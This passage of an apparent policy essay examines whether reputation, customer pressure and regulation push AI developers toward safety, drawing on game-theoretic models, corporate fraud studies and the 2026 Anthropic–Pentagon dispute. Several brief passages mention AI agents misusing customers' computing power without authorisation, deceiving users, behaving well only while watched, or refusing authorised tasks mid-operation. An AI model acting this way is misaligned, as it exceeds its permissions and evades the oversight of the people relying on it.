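| | Customer trusts | Customer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer is careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Carelessness earns the developer one point more, whatever the customer does. If they met only once, the developer would be careless, the customer would expect it, and each would get 1 point. Both would do better if the developer were careful and the customer trusted it.

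Customers see only a good or bad signal of whether the developer was careful, such as a year without an accident or a year with one. The chance of a good signal is p if the developer was careful and q if it was careless (q here is not the chance of detection). When customers know that the developer acts only in its own interest, it can earn at most 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) on average, if it is patient and the signal is accurate enough. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.3, the limit is 1.83. A more accurate signal, with p at 0.99 and q at 0.1, raises the limit to 1.99, which is one argument for better audits.

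Suppose customers think the developer might be committed to never cutting corners. A self-interested developer can profit from that belief by behaving carefully. Fudenberg and Levine had shown earlier that a very patient player could expect to earn close to the full payoff of 2 this way, averaged over the whole game, but Cripps and colleagues show that the effect is temporary.

A well-established reputation makes each new piece of evidence matter less. Suppose a developer that is always careful has a good year with probability p = 0.9, and one that is always careless does with probability q = 0.3. If a customer thinks the two types are equally likely, one bad year cuts their confidence that the developer is careful from 50 to 12.5 percent. A customer who starts out 99.9 percent sure is still 99.3 percent sure after the same bad year and puts it down to bad luck. A trusted developer can therefore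 cut a corner and lose almost no trust. It has the same reason to do so again, and over time bad years accumulate until customers almost certainly learn what kind of developer they are dealing with.

Customers can't avoid this by deciding to trust the developer completely. If they expected even a self-interested developer to be careful every time, they would blame every accident on bad luck. Accidents would then not hurt the developer's reputation, so it would have no reason to be careful.

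A reputation for care can still last in some cases. If customers could see conduct directly, a single lapse would expose the developer, and the fear of exposure could keep it careful indefinitely. A reputation can also last if careful conduct immediately earns back what it costs. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations could also have lasting effects if something keeps renewing customers' doubts about a firm, such as the possibility that its character changes over time. A new chief executive or a rewritten safety framework might renew doubts about an AI developer, giving customers a reason to take the next accident seriously.

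The theorem concerns the very long run and gives no timescale for the decline. A young developer whose customers are still making up their minds about it has much more to lose from an accident than one that customers have trusted for a decade. If the most dangerous decisions in AI come within the next few years, the short horizons discussed above may matter more than this slow loss of reputation.

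### Whom the market punishes

Economists usually use share prices to estimate how much a damaged reputation costs a company. They compare the company's return in the days around the first news of misconduct with the return predicted from the movement of the whole market. They then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs from the resulting loss and call the remainder the reputational loss. If a company loses $30 million in market value and pays $5 million in penalties, they attribute $25 million to reputation. This figure reflects what investors expect the company's partners to do, but it also includes the effect of anything else that depresses the shares.

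Two studies of corporate fraud attribute most of the resulting loss in market value to damaged reputation. A 1993 paper by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, summarised by the University of Washington, examined companies accused of defrauding private parties, such as customers or suppliers. The companies lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, and legal costs accounted for only 5.5 percent of that. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost future sales or higher costs. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, found a similar pattern for companies that had misstated their accounts. Lost reputation accounted for 66.6 percent of the fall in value and expected legal penalties for 8.8 percent. The rest was the correction of a share price that the false accounts had inflated.

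The result for pollution was very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with data on fines for 148 of them. Shares fell 1.69 percent on average when the press first reported an allegation. But in the cases with penalty data, shares fell only 0.62 percent, while legal penalties averaged 2.26 percent of the company's market value.

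When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about 20.5 percent of the loss in value, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Companies with larger fines lost more market value, but neither the type of harm nor the cost of the clean-up made a measurable difference.

An earlier version of the study, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), explains why fraud and pollution might differ. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, it harms the fishermen downstream, but its customers still get plating as good as before and have no direct reason to leave.

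Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the pollution result with the original data and then repeated the analysis on more recent violations. Share prices fell less than they had after the earlier violations, and the reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' size.

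Fraud and pollution differ in more than who they harm, so a comparison within one industry is more convincing. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) examined penalties that the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange imposed between 2001 and 2011. At the time, the British authorities normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, so investors didn't have to guess at future fines. From 341 cases, Armour and colleagues kept the 40 that involved listed companies and had no leaks or other news that could confound the results.

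In the 26 cases where a firm had wronged its customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products, its shares fell 2.62 percent on average over three days. In the 14 cases where the victims were outsiders, as with lax controls on money laundering, shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24 percent. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, though the second group was small. Overall, reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines. These losses were unrelated to the size of the fine and were smaller for larger firms.

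The losses from financial crime are probably smaller than the older studies suggest. De Batz and Kočenda combined 480 estimates from 111 studies and found that researchers were more likely to publish large losses than small ones. The published losses averaged 1.8 percent for each day studied, which fell to about 0.5 percent after correcting for this bias. The corrected loss is still above zero, but it narrows the gap between fraud and pollution. Legal costs would also make up a larger share of a smaller loss, so the 5.5 percent figure for fraud may be too low.

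Trade data suggest that business partners do sometimes punish harm to outsiders. Bisetti and She, in *ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains*, found that American companies cut their imports by 31.8 percent when a foreign supplier had an environmental or social incident. The cuts were larger among listed importers whose investors cared strongly about such issues, and suppliers that faced larger cuts behaved better in later years. So a buyer not directly affected by the harm may still act if its shareholders insist. Some buyers may also have acted out of ordinary self-interest, because they feared the incident would interrupt deliveries.

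With a loss of 31.8 percent in the worked example and detection still at 50 percent, the developer's expected cost would be 159. That is well above the original 100 but not enough to deter a shortcut worth 300. An importer can also replace a foreign factory more easily than most businesses could replace one of the few leading AI developers.

### Would a customer care about a catastrophe?

Most catastrophic risks are externalities, so a self-interested customer has little reason to pay for a safer developer. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, and a bank could lower its probability by one in ten million by choosing the safer of two developers. That choice would be worth $10 million to the world, but only $100 to the bank if it would bear one hundred-thousandth of the damage.

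Choosing a safer developer may not be the best way for a customer to protect strangers. A developer can also reduce danger by publishing its safety research so that competitors can use it. If customers reward a developer only for having safer products than its competitors, it has a reason to keep its best methods secret. Its own models might then become safer while everyone else's stay as dangerous as they were.

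The most promising reply is that everyday reliability overlaps with safety against catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent hired to process invoices diverts some of the customer's computing power to a task nobody authorised. The customer objects because it is paying for that computing power, but the behaviour is also a warning that a more capable version might escape control. A developer that trains its agents not to do this serves both the customer and the public, and it can advertise the result. Similarly, security measures that protect customers' data from intruders may also help protect the model itself.

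Customers might also treat recklessness towards outsiders as a sign of how a company treats everyone. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine cite an argument that a firm caught falsifying documents or discharging waste might lead customers to doubt its products. The small reputational losses in the pollution studies suggest that few customers reason this way, or that they soon stop. The inference may be stronger in AI, because customers can test a batch of chemicals but can't test everything a model might do, so they have to rely more on the developer's honesty.

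The overlap between what customers want and what safety requires varies with the danger. It is probably greatest for agents that disobey instructions or deceive their users, because customers encounter mild forms of both. It is much weaker for misuse. A model that would help a stranger build a biological weapon processes invoices just as well as one that would refuse, and a strict filter may irritate customers by blocking legitimate work in a hospital or laboratory.

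Customers also have trouble detecting rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous once in every ten million tasks, a customer that runs a hundred thousand tasks a year has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it that year. Across all customers, the same agent might do it every day. A model that behaves well only while watched would give customers even less warning. A developer that listened only to its customers would therefore fix the frequent, visible failures first and could ignore the rare and hidden ones without losing sales.

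## Do models of the AI market predict that reputation makes developers safer?

The inequality in the previous section describes one developer's decision and takes its partners' reactions as given. Several research groups have built models in which client firms also choose their own spending on safety, and users choose whether to adopt a product or check it first. In most of these models, reputation can make developers safer, but only if the harm falls on customers and somebody can easily find out what the developer is doing.

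### When client firms pay for the accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one AI developer serves several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the developer loses nothing directly. The players move in this order:

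1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the developer.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do on its own version of the model.
4. The firms compete for consumers by choosing how much to produce.

At each step the players foresee how the later steps will turn out. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

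Here a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that training can't prevent. The term b/n^β is the cost of the accidents that more training would prevent, where b measures how expensive those accidents are for the firm, n is the amount of safety data used to train its version, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the cost of avoidable accidents.

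The firm collects k examples and the developer collects N, which gives n = k + N^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's examples fit any one firm's task less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples help a firm as much as 100 of its own, but they help all the developer's clients at once.

Each firm has a target for n, beyond which more data would cost more than it saves. The firm makes up any shortfall between what the developer provides and this target. If the target is 100 and the developer's work counts for 60, the firm adds 40.

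Competition generally pushes this target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from its rivals, but their loss offsets its gain when profits are added up across the industry. With ten firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm gains four times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. If β is 1, each firm aims for twice as much safety data as it would if they acted as a cartel.

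That doesn't mean the firms do too much for the public, because the industry's profit optimum excludes any harm to consumers that the firms don't have to pay for. Competition also has an opposite effect in the model, because more rivals leave each firm with less profit to protect, which lowers its target.

### How fees carry part of the benefit upstream

The developer in Tsoy's model has no reputation of its own to lose, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. In its negotiations with each firm, the developer recovers the cost of running the AI model and gets a share φ of the firm's gain from using it. If φ is 0.5 and the firms pay a flat subscription, the developer gets half of what each firm saves through better safety. If they instead pay per token (a small unit of text that the AI model processes), the developer gets less and invests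 less in safety.

Since the developer collects only part of the benefit, it may invest too little. Suppose $6 million of training would save each of ten firms $1 million of safety work. The industry as a whole would gain $4 million. But with φ at 0.5, the developer would collect only $5 million in extra fees, so it wouldn't do the training. The firms would be willing to pay the missing $1 million together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

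In this example, the final products are equally safe either way, because the firms do the work themselves at greater expense. The developer's reluctance makes products less safe only when the best safety level for the industry is higher than the firms' own target.

Making the developer liable for accidents might change less than expected. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it, and investment stays the same. Adding new liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety, but it also reduces everyone's profit and so leaves less business worth protecting.

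Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. If an accident harmed only strangers and nobody made the firms pay, b would be zero in the formulas, so the firms would aim for no extra safety and the developer would have nothing to sell them. Client firms can therefore pass pressure up the supply chain only for harms that already cause them losses.

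### How a weak standard can lower safety

The basic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose system to some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue in proportions they agreed on beforehand.

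In the simplest version, the developer provides safety level D and the specialist raises it to S, the level of the finished product. Revenue equals S, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the developer earns S/2 − D² and the specialist earns S/2 − (S − D)². The table shows what happens with no rule, with a minimum standard for the specialist alone, and with standards for both.

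| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's level, D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Finished product, S | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done. If the developer did nothing, the product would end up at 0.25 with half as much revenue, so the developer does its share. Introducing a standard of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeded that level. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself if necessary, so it stops investing and still collects half the revenue. The specialist does all the work for almost no profit.

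Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, at least one weak standard backfires in this way. The range of standards that backfire widens as the developer's share grows.

Standards for both companies avoid the problem and leave both better off. The companies couldn't achieve this just by making promises, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 and stopping there (0.313) than by going on to 1 (0.250). The developer foresees this and holds back. Standards make each company's promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some firms openly call for regulation.

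The same reasoning applies to reputation sanctions. Suppose hospitals refused to buy any medical chatbot with a safety rating below a minimum, but never asked about the underlying model. If they enforced the minimum strictly, it would work like a legal standard for the specialist, here the chatbot's maker, and the model's developer could leave the safety work to that company. Customers could prevent this by also setting a minimum for the underlying model.

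In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard never reduces safety, though a very strict one can drive firms away from AI or the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and not modelling competition or fee negotiations directly. The details of the two models support this explanation. Tsoy's firms have a target for total safety, so they make up for a developer's neglect even without a rule, and a weak standard changes nothing. The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model does so only when a rule requires it.

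The timing of the negotiations also matters. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after they see the developer's investment, so a developer that invests less receives a smaller fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer secures its share of the revenue before it invests. A weak standard is therefore more likely to backfire where a developer has signed a long revenue-sharing agreement in advance than where clients can renegotiate with each new model.

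### Games in which players copy what works

Companies and users rarely calculate as carefully as the players in these supply-chain models. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that people notice who is doing well and imitate them. If a fraction x of users follow some strategy, that fraction changes at the rate

x × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff)

Strategies that earn more than average spread, and the others die out. Researchers then look for stable outcomes, which the population returns to after a small disturbance.

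Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, apply this to users, developers and regulators. Users either adopt an AI product or don't. Developers can make it safe at an extra cost, and regulators can pay to enforce the rules or save the money. A developer gets the income from a sale whether the product is safe or not, but pays a fine if it is unsafe and the regulator is enforcing. Making safe products therefore pays when

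u × x × z > c

where u is the fine, x the share of users who adopt, z the share of regulators who enforce, and c the extra cost of safety. With a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, x × z has to be more than one third.

In the basic version of the model, the share of regulators who enforce the rules (z) falls to zero. Enforcement costs a regulator money, and its funding depends only on how many people use AI, so regulators who don't enforce the rules always earn more than those who do. The others copy them, and developers stop making safe products, however large the fine is. Everybody then adopts AI if unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, and nobody does if it does more harm than good.

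Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In one, governments reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Enforcement returns, but it can lapse again once most developers are safe, because regulators then have hardly anyone to catch and stop looking. Unsafe products then come back.

The more durable remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, so that a lax regulator loses its funding. If that funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator does better by enforcing once more than one user in eight follows this rule, even when there are no offenders left to catch. The remedy fails if enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding is worth.

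The regulator's reputation is the one that matters here, and the developer responds only to the fine. The result is still relevant to private safety ratings and audits, and Alalawi and colleagues have private audit firms in mind as well as public bodies. An auditor that earns the same income whether or not it checks thoroughly has the same incentive as the lax regulator, unless its customers can recognise thorough checks and care about them.

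### Journalists and reviewers as a source of reputation

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth group, journalists and other commentators who recommend whether to adopt a product. A commentator can pay to investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or can guess. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's own reputation and wrong ones damage it. From the payoffs, investigating is worthwhile when

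y × p × (g + l) > i

where y is the share of users who follow recommendations, p the chance that a guess is wrong, g the gain from being right, l the loss from being wrong, and i the cost of investigating. If guesses are usually right, or hardly anyone is listening, nobody pays for serious investigation.

The commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, users who follow the commentators buy the safe product and avoid the unsafe one, so safety is profitable whenever a sale is worth more than the cost of safety. If they investigate regulators, those users reject every product under a lax regulator, including the safe ones, so a careful developer who has spent money on safety sells them nothing. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that media can act as a kind of soft regulation where formal rules are missing, provided somebody manages the costs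 and incentives of good reporting.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator altogether, which gives the clearest test of what reputation can do by itself. Users have four strategies. They can always adopt, never adopt, follow free media that guess at random, or pay for good media that identify a developer correctly with probability q. The payoffs imply that safe products earn a developer more when

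(2q − 1) × B × m > c

where B is the value of a sale, m the share of users who follow good media, and c the extra cost of safety. Only users of good media appear on the left-hand side. Everyone else is equally likely to buy from a safe developer or an unsafe one, so they give developers no reason to be careful.

Safe development is more profitable for developers only if at least 31 percent of users follow good media, assuming the media are right 90 percent of the time, a sale is worth 0.4 and safety costs 0.1. If safety costs 0.2, the share rises to 63 percent. If the media are right only 50 percent of the time, no number of readers is enough. In the simulations, safe development collapsed when its extra cost rose above about 0.25, or when good media cost users more than about 0.35.

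Even when reputation makes developers safer in this model, the effect comes and goes in cycles. While most products are safe, paying for good media seems like a waste of money, and users start adopting every product. Developers notice that they can sell these users unsafe products. Users get hurt and return to the good media, unsafe developers lose business, and the cycle starts again.

The outcome also depends on the market's starting mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, and 38.6 percent of them ended in collapse, with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. In one example, the market kept cycling when half the developers were safe at the start but collapsed when only 45 percent were. In a separate simulation, where users and developers occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the market could recover from such a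 collapse. Some experimentation may therefore be enough to restart a collapsed market.

### Trust as checking less often

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song et al., 2026) models users who deal with the same developer many times and can check its conduct themselves, though each check reduces their payoff. It defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt the product without checking, and some never adopt it. A third group checks every time and stops using the product after seeing unsafe conduct. A fourth starts the same way but checks only occasionally after several good rounds. A fifth keeps checking safe developers every time, but after several bad rounds it gives up on a developer and rarely checks whether the developer has improved.

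A safe developer earns B − c per round, where B is the value of a sale and c is the extra cost of safety. An unsafe developer earns B − v per round from a user who never checks, where v is a penalty such as a fine. A user who checks leaves after the first bad round, so the unsafe developer averages (B − v)/r over r rounds.

When no users check whether a product is safe, safety is more profitable for the developer only if the penalty for being unsafe, v, exceeds the cost of safety, c. When everyone checks, an unsafe developer also loses all its later sales. In the main example, a sale is worth 4, safety costs 0.5, the penalty is only 0.1, and there are ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one earns an average of 3.9 per round from users who never check and 0.39 from those who do. If everyone tries the product, safety is therefore more profitable as long as at least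 about 12 percent of users check. A fairly small group of users who check can protect the rest, who free-ride on their effort.

However, that group is hard to sustain. Once developers are safe, users who don't check save money, and others copy them. Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last in a very large population:

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts | Unsafe AI does users more harm than good |
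| Developers are unsafe and everybody adopts | Unsafe AI still benefits users, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Developers are safe and everybody adopts | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

The safe outcome requires a sufficient penalty because hardly anyone is still checking once the market gets there. But a sufficient penalty doesn't guarantee the safe outcome. If unsafe AI is harmful, no adoption is also a stable outcome, and which of the two the market reaches depends on where it starts.

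In the simulations, developers became fully safe when the checking cost was low, even with a penalty of 0.1, far below the safety cost of 0.5. At a checking cost of 0.5, the market cycled between safe and unsafe development. At a checking cost of 1, a quarter of what a user gains from a safe product, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

Cooperation was more robust when players learned from their own trial and error instead of copying others, because some users always kept checking. In the main version of that simulation, development stayed mostly safe at a checking cost of 1, but safety began to deteriorate at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. Easier checking therefore helps under either assumption about learning, which supports the case for published test results and independent audits.

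The model probably makes checking look more effective than it is. In it, every check reveals whether a developer is safe, whereas the safety ratings discussed earlier often disagree. Developers are also either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so they can't behave well until users relax and then cut corners. In Cripps and colleagues' theorem, the temptation to do this erodes reputations.

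### What reputation needs, and who is missing

Reputation plays quite different roles in the six models. The table shows what customers can achieve in each without outside help, and what else is needed for safe products.

| Model | What reputation or customer pressure does alone | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Makes client firms invest, and passes part of the benefit to the developer through fees | Accidents that cost the client firms money |
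| Laufer and colleagues | Rewards safety through higher revenue, but both companies hold back | Standards for both companies |
| Alalawi and colleagues | Keeps regulators honest, but doesn't reward safe developers directly | Fines, and enforcement that costs less than it earns |
| Balabanova and colleagues | Directs sales to safe developers if commentators investigate them | Commentators who gain from being right |
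| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Sustains safe development for long periods, with relapses | Accurate, affordable media and a good enough start |
| Bashir and colleagues | Deters unsafe conduct while some users keep checking | Cheap checking, and a penalty above the cost of safety once users relax |

Penalties for unsafe developers and checking by customers can partly replace each other. A large, certain penalty keeps developers behaving safely even if customers don't check, and customers who check can make up for a small penalty. But customers check less when developers have been behaving safely, so a penalty that doesn't depend on checking is most useful when the market seems safe and customers have stopped checking.

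These conclusions are about mechanisms and aren't forecasts. The researchers chose the numbers to show how the models behave, so the 31 percent and 12 percent thresholds don't estimate how many real customers would have to be attentive. Copying also describes the behavior of millions of users better than that of a handful of leading developers. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies, in which falling behind for a few months might hurt a company more than any fine.

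In these models, the product harms only the people who buy or use it, or those people have to pay for the harm it does to others. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues state that their model leaves out consequences for society at large. So the models don't cover the externalities discussed earlier, which include most catastrophic risks.

Another reason the evolutionary models are a poor guide to catastrophes is that their players learn from repeated failures. A market that alternates between careful and careless periods might be acceptable when the worst result is a leaked conversation or a bad answer about a hotel booking, but not if a single careless period could cause an irreversible disaster.

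None of the six models includes decisions by chip makers, cloud providers, insurers or investors, whether alone or as a group. Their refusals to deal with a developer could be added to Bashir and colleagues' model as a larger penalty v, since the algebra is the same whether the loss comes from a fine or a lost contract. But the penalty is a given in that model, so it leaves out the collective-action problem among these partners. The closest parallel is in Alalawi and colleagues' model, where regulators stop enforcing the rules unless somebody rewards them.

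## What happened when customers turned on an AI developer?

The models above assume that some share of users are attentive. Real numbers came in early 2026, when many people deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had agreed to work with the American military. In the same dispute, the US government, also a customer, turned on OpenAI's rival Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason: Anthropic had limited what the military could do with its AI models.

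### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

Anthropic already worked for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The military used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In negotiations over the terms, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked to exclude mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

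Anthropic argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, added that the company had no wish to take part in operational decisions, which belong to the military. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Hegseth also argued that a model with too many restrictions could shut down in the middle of an operation.

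After months of talks, Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract and label the company a national security risk. Amodei refused to give way. On Friday, February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier supported Anthropic's stand, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

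OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the military needs strong models and that the company wanted to calm relations between the government and AI developers. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not get the label. OpenAI said it would keep Anthropic's two limits and add a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce all three, it would run the models only in its own cloud deployment, operate the safety filters itself and keep its security-cleared staff involved.

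The contract's wording is weaker than that summary suggests. It allows the system to be used for any lawful purpose, and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the company's assurances about mass surveillance in particular appeared misleading.

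### What the label required of contractors

Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. The company received the formal letter on March 4, and Amodei read it as much narrower, barring contractors only from using Claude as a direct part of their work for the Pentagon. Under that reading, an aircraft manufacturer would have to stop using Claude on a fighter jet project but could keep using it for accounting.

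The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised contractors to check their contracts for supply-chain risk clauses. It warned that the government or a prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract and hires others) might instruct them to stop using Anthropic's products on covered work. One customer's refusal can therefore spread down the supply chain to companies that have no dispute with the developer. These companies don't have to wait for one another to act, because the clauses bind all of them at once. A government could use similar clauses to demand a minimum standard of safety.

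Hegseth had invoked two different laws (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief), so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The courts have since reached opposite results.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Suspended on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
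| Main ruling | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), one of her reasons was that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's broad order to contractors.

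The majority in Washington found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*). On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

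The designation is partly a legal penalty and partly a customer's refusal to buy. Anthropic puts the business it lost through the designation in the billions of dollars, and says its good name also suffered as it prepared to list its shares (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in a high figure, but the Washington court accepted in April that the company would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" while the case went on (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

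If the losses are close to that size, the heaviest sanction in the episode fell on a developer for refusing to relax its safety limits. A powerful customer can pressure developers to lower their standards as easily as to raise them. The refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI, since a competitor took the work the same day.

### How many people left ChatGPT?

The best-known figure comes from the analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. One-star reviews rose 775 percent that Saturday. Over the four days to March 3, uninstalls ran at about three times their usual rate. Lee doesn't give the number of people who deleted the app, which could still be small despite the large percentage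 increase.

The other American figures show the changes from one day to the next:

| | Friday, Feb 27 | Saturday, Feb 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |

Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days. ChatGPT's downloads fell on Saturday, but they had risen on Friday, so the drop only returned them to about Thursday's level. By Sunday they were about 6 percent below that level. ChatGPT's daily users were down only 2 percent on the previous week. Visits to its website fell 17 percent, but that figure seems to compare a Sunday with a Monday, and people may use the site less at weekends.

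Claude's audience could grow sharply while ChatGPT's barely shrank because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60 percent.

Organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed far larger numbers. The campaign had started before the Pentagon deal, when records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Trump. At an early stage, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported a little over 17,000 signed pledges. In the week after the deal, the organisers claimed a total of 2.5 million, which included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT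 grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

The claimed total later grew to four million. The Tom's Guide article *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* found that it also included petition signatures and social media shares, so someone who signed a petition and shared several posts could be counted more than once.

The campaign has given two very different numbers for actual cancellations. In March, the campaign said on its website that 1.5 million people were cancelling paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. In a later interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers claimed 4.5 million members and estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org, the non-profit that published the interview, had not verified either figure.

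The number of cancellations, 200,000 or 1.5 million, determines whether the boycott cost OpenAI more than its $200 million contract was worth. At $20 a month, 200,000 lost subscriptions would reduce revenue by $48 million a year, and the losses would take more than four years to exceed $200 million. Losing 1.5 million would reduce revenue by $360 million a year and pass that total in under seven months. A comparison of profits could look different.

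Neither number of cancellations was large enough to threaten the company. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 900 million, its paying subscribers at about 50 million, and OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 at about $30 billion. On those figures, 200,000 cancellations would mean losing 0.4 percent of subscribers and 0.16 percent of the target revenue, and 1.5 million would mean losing 3 percent and 1.2 percent. In the earlier inequality, s, the share of future profit that a developer loses when partners find out, was probably very small, even though q, the chance that they find out, was close to 1.

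### Other reasons for leaving

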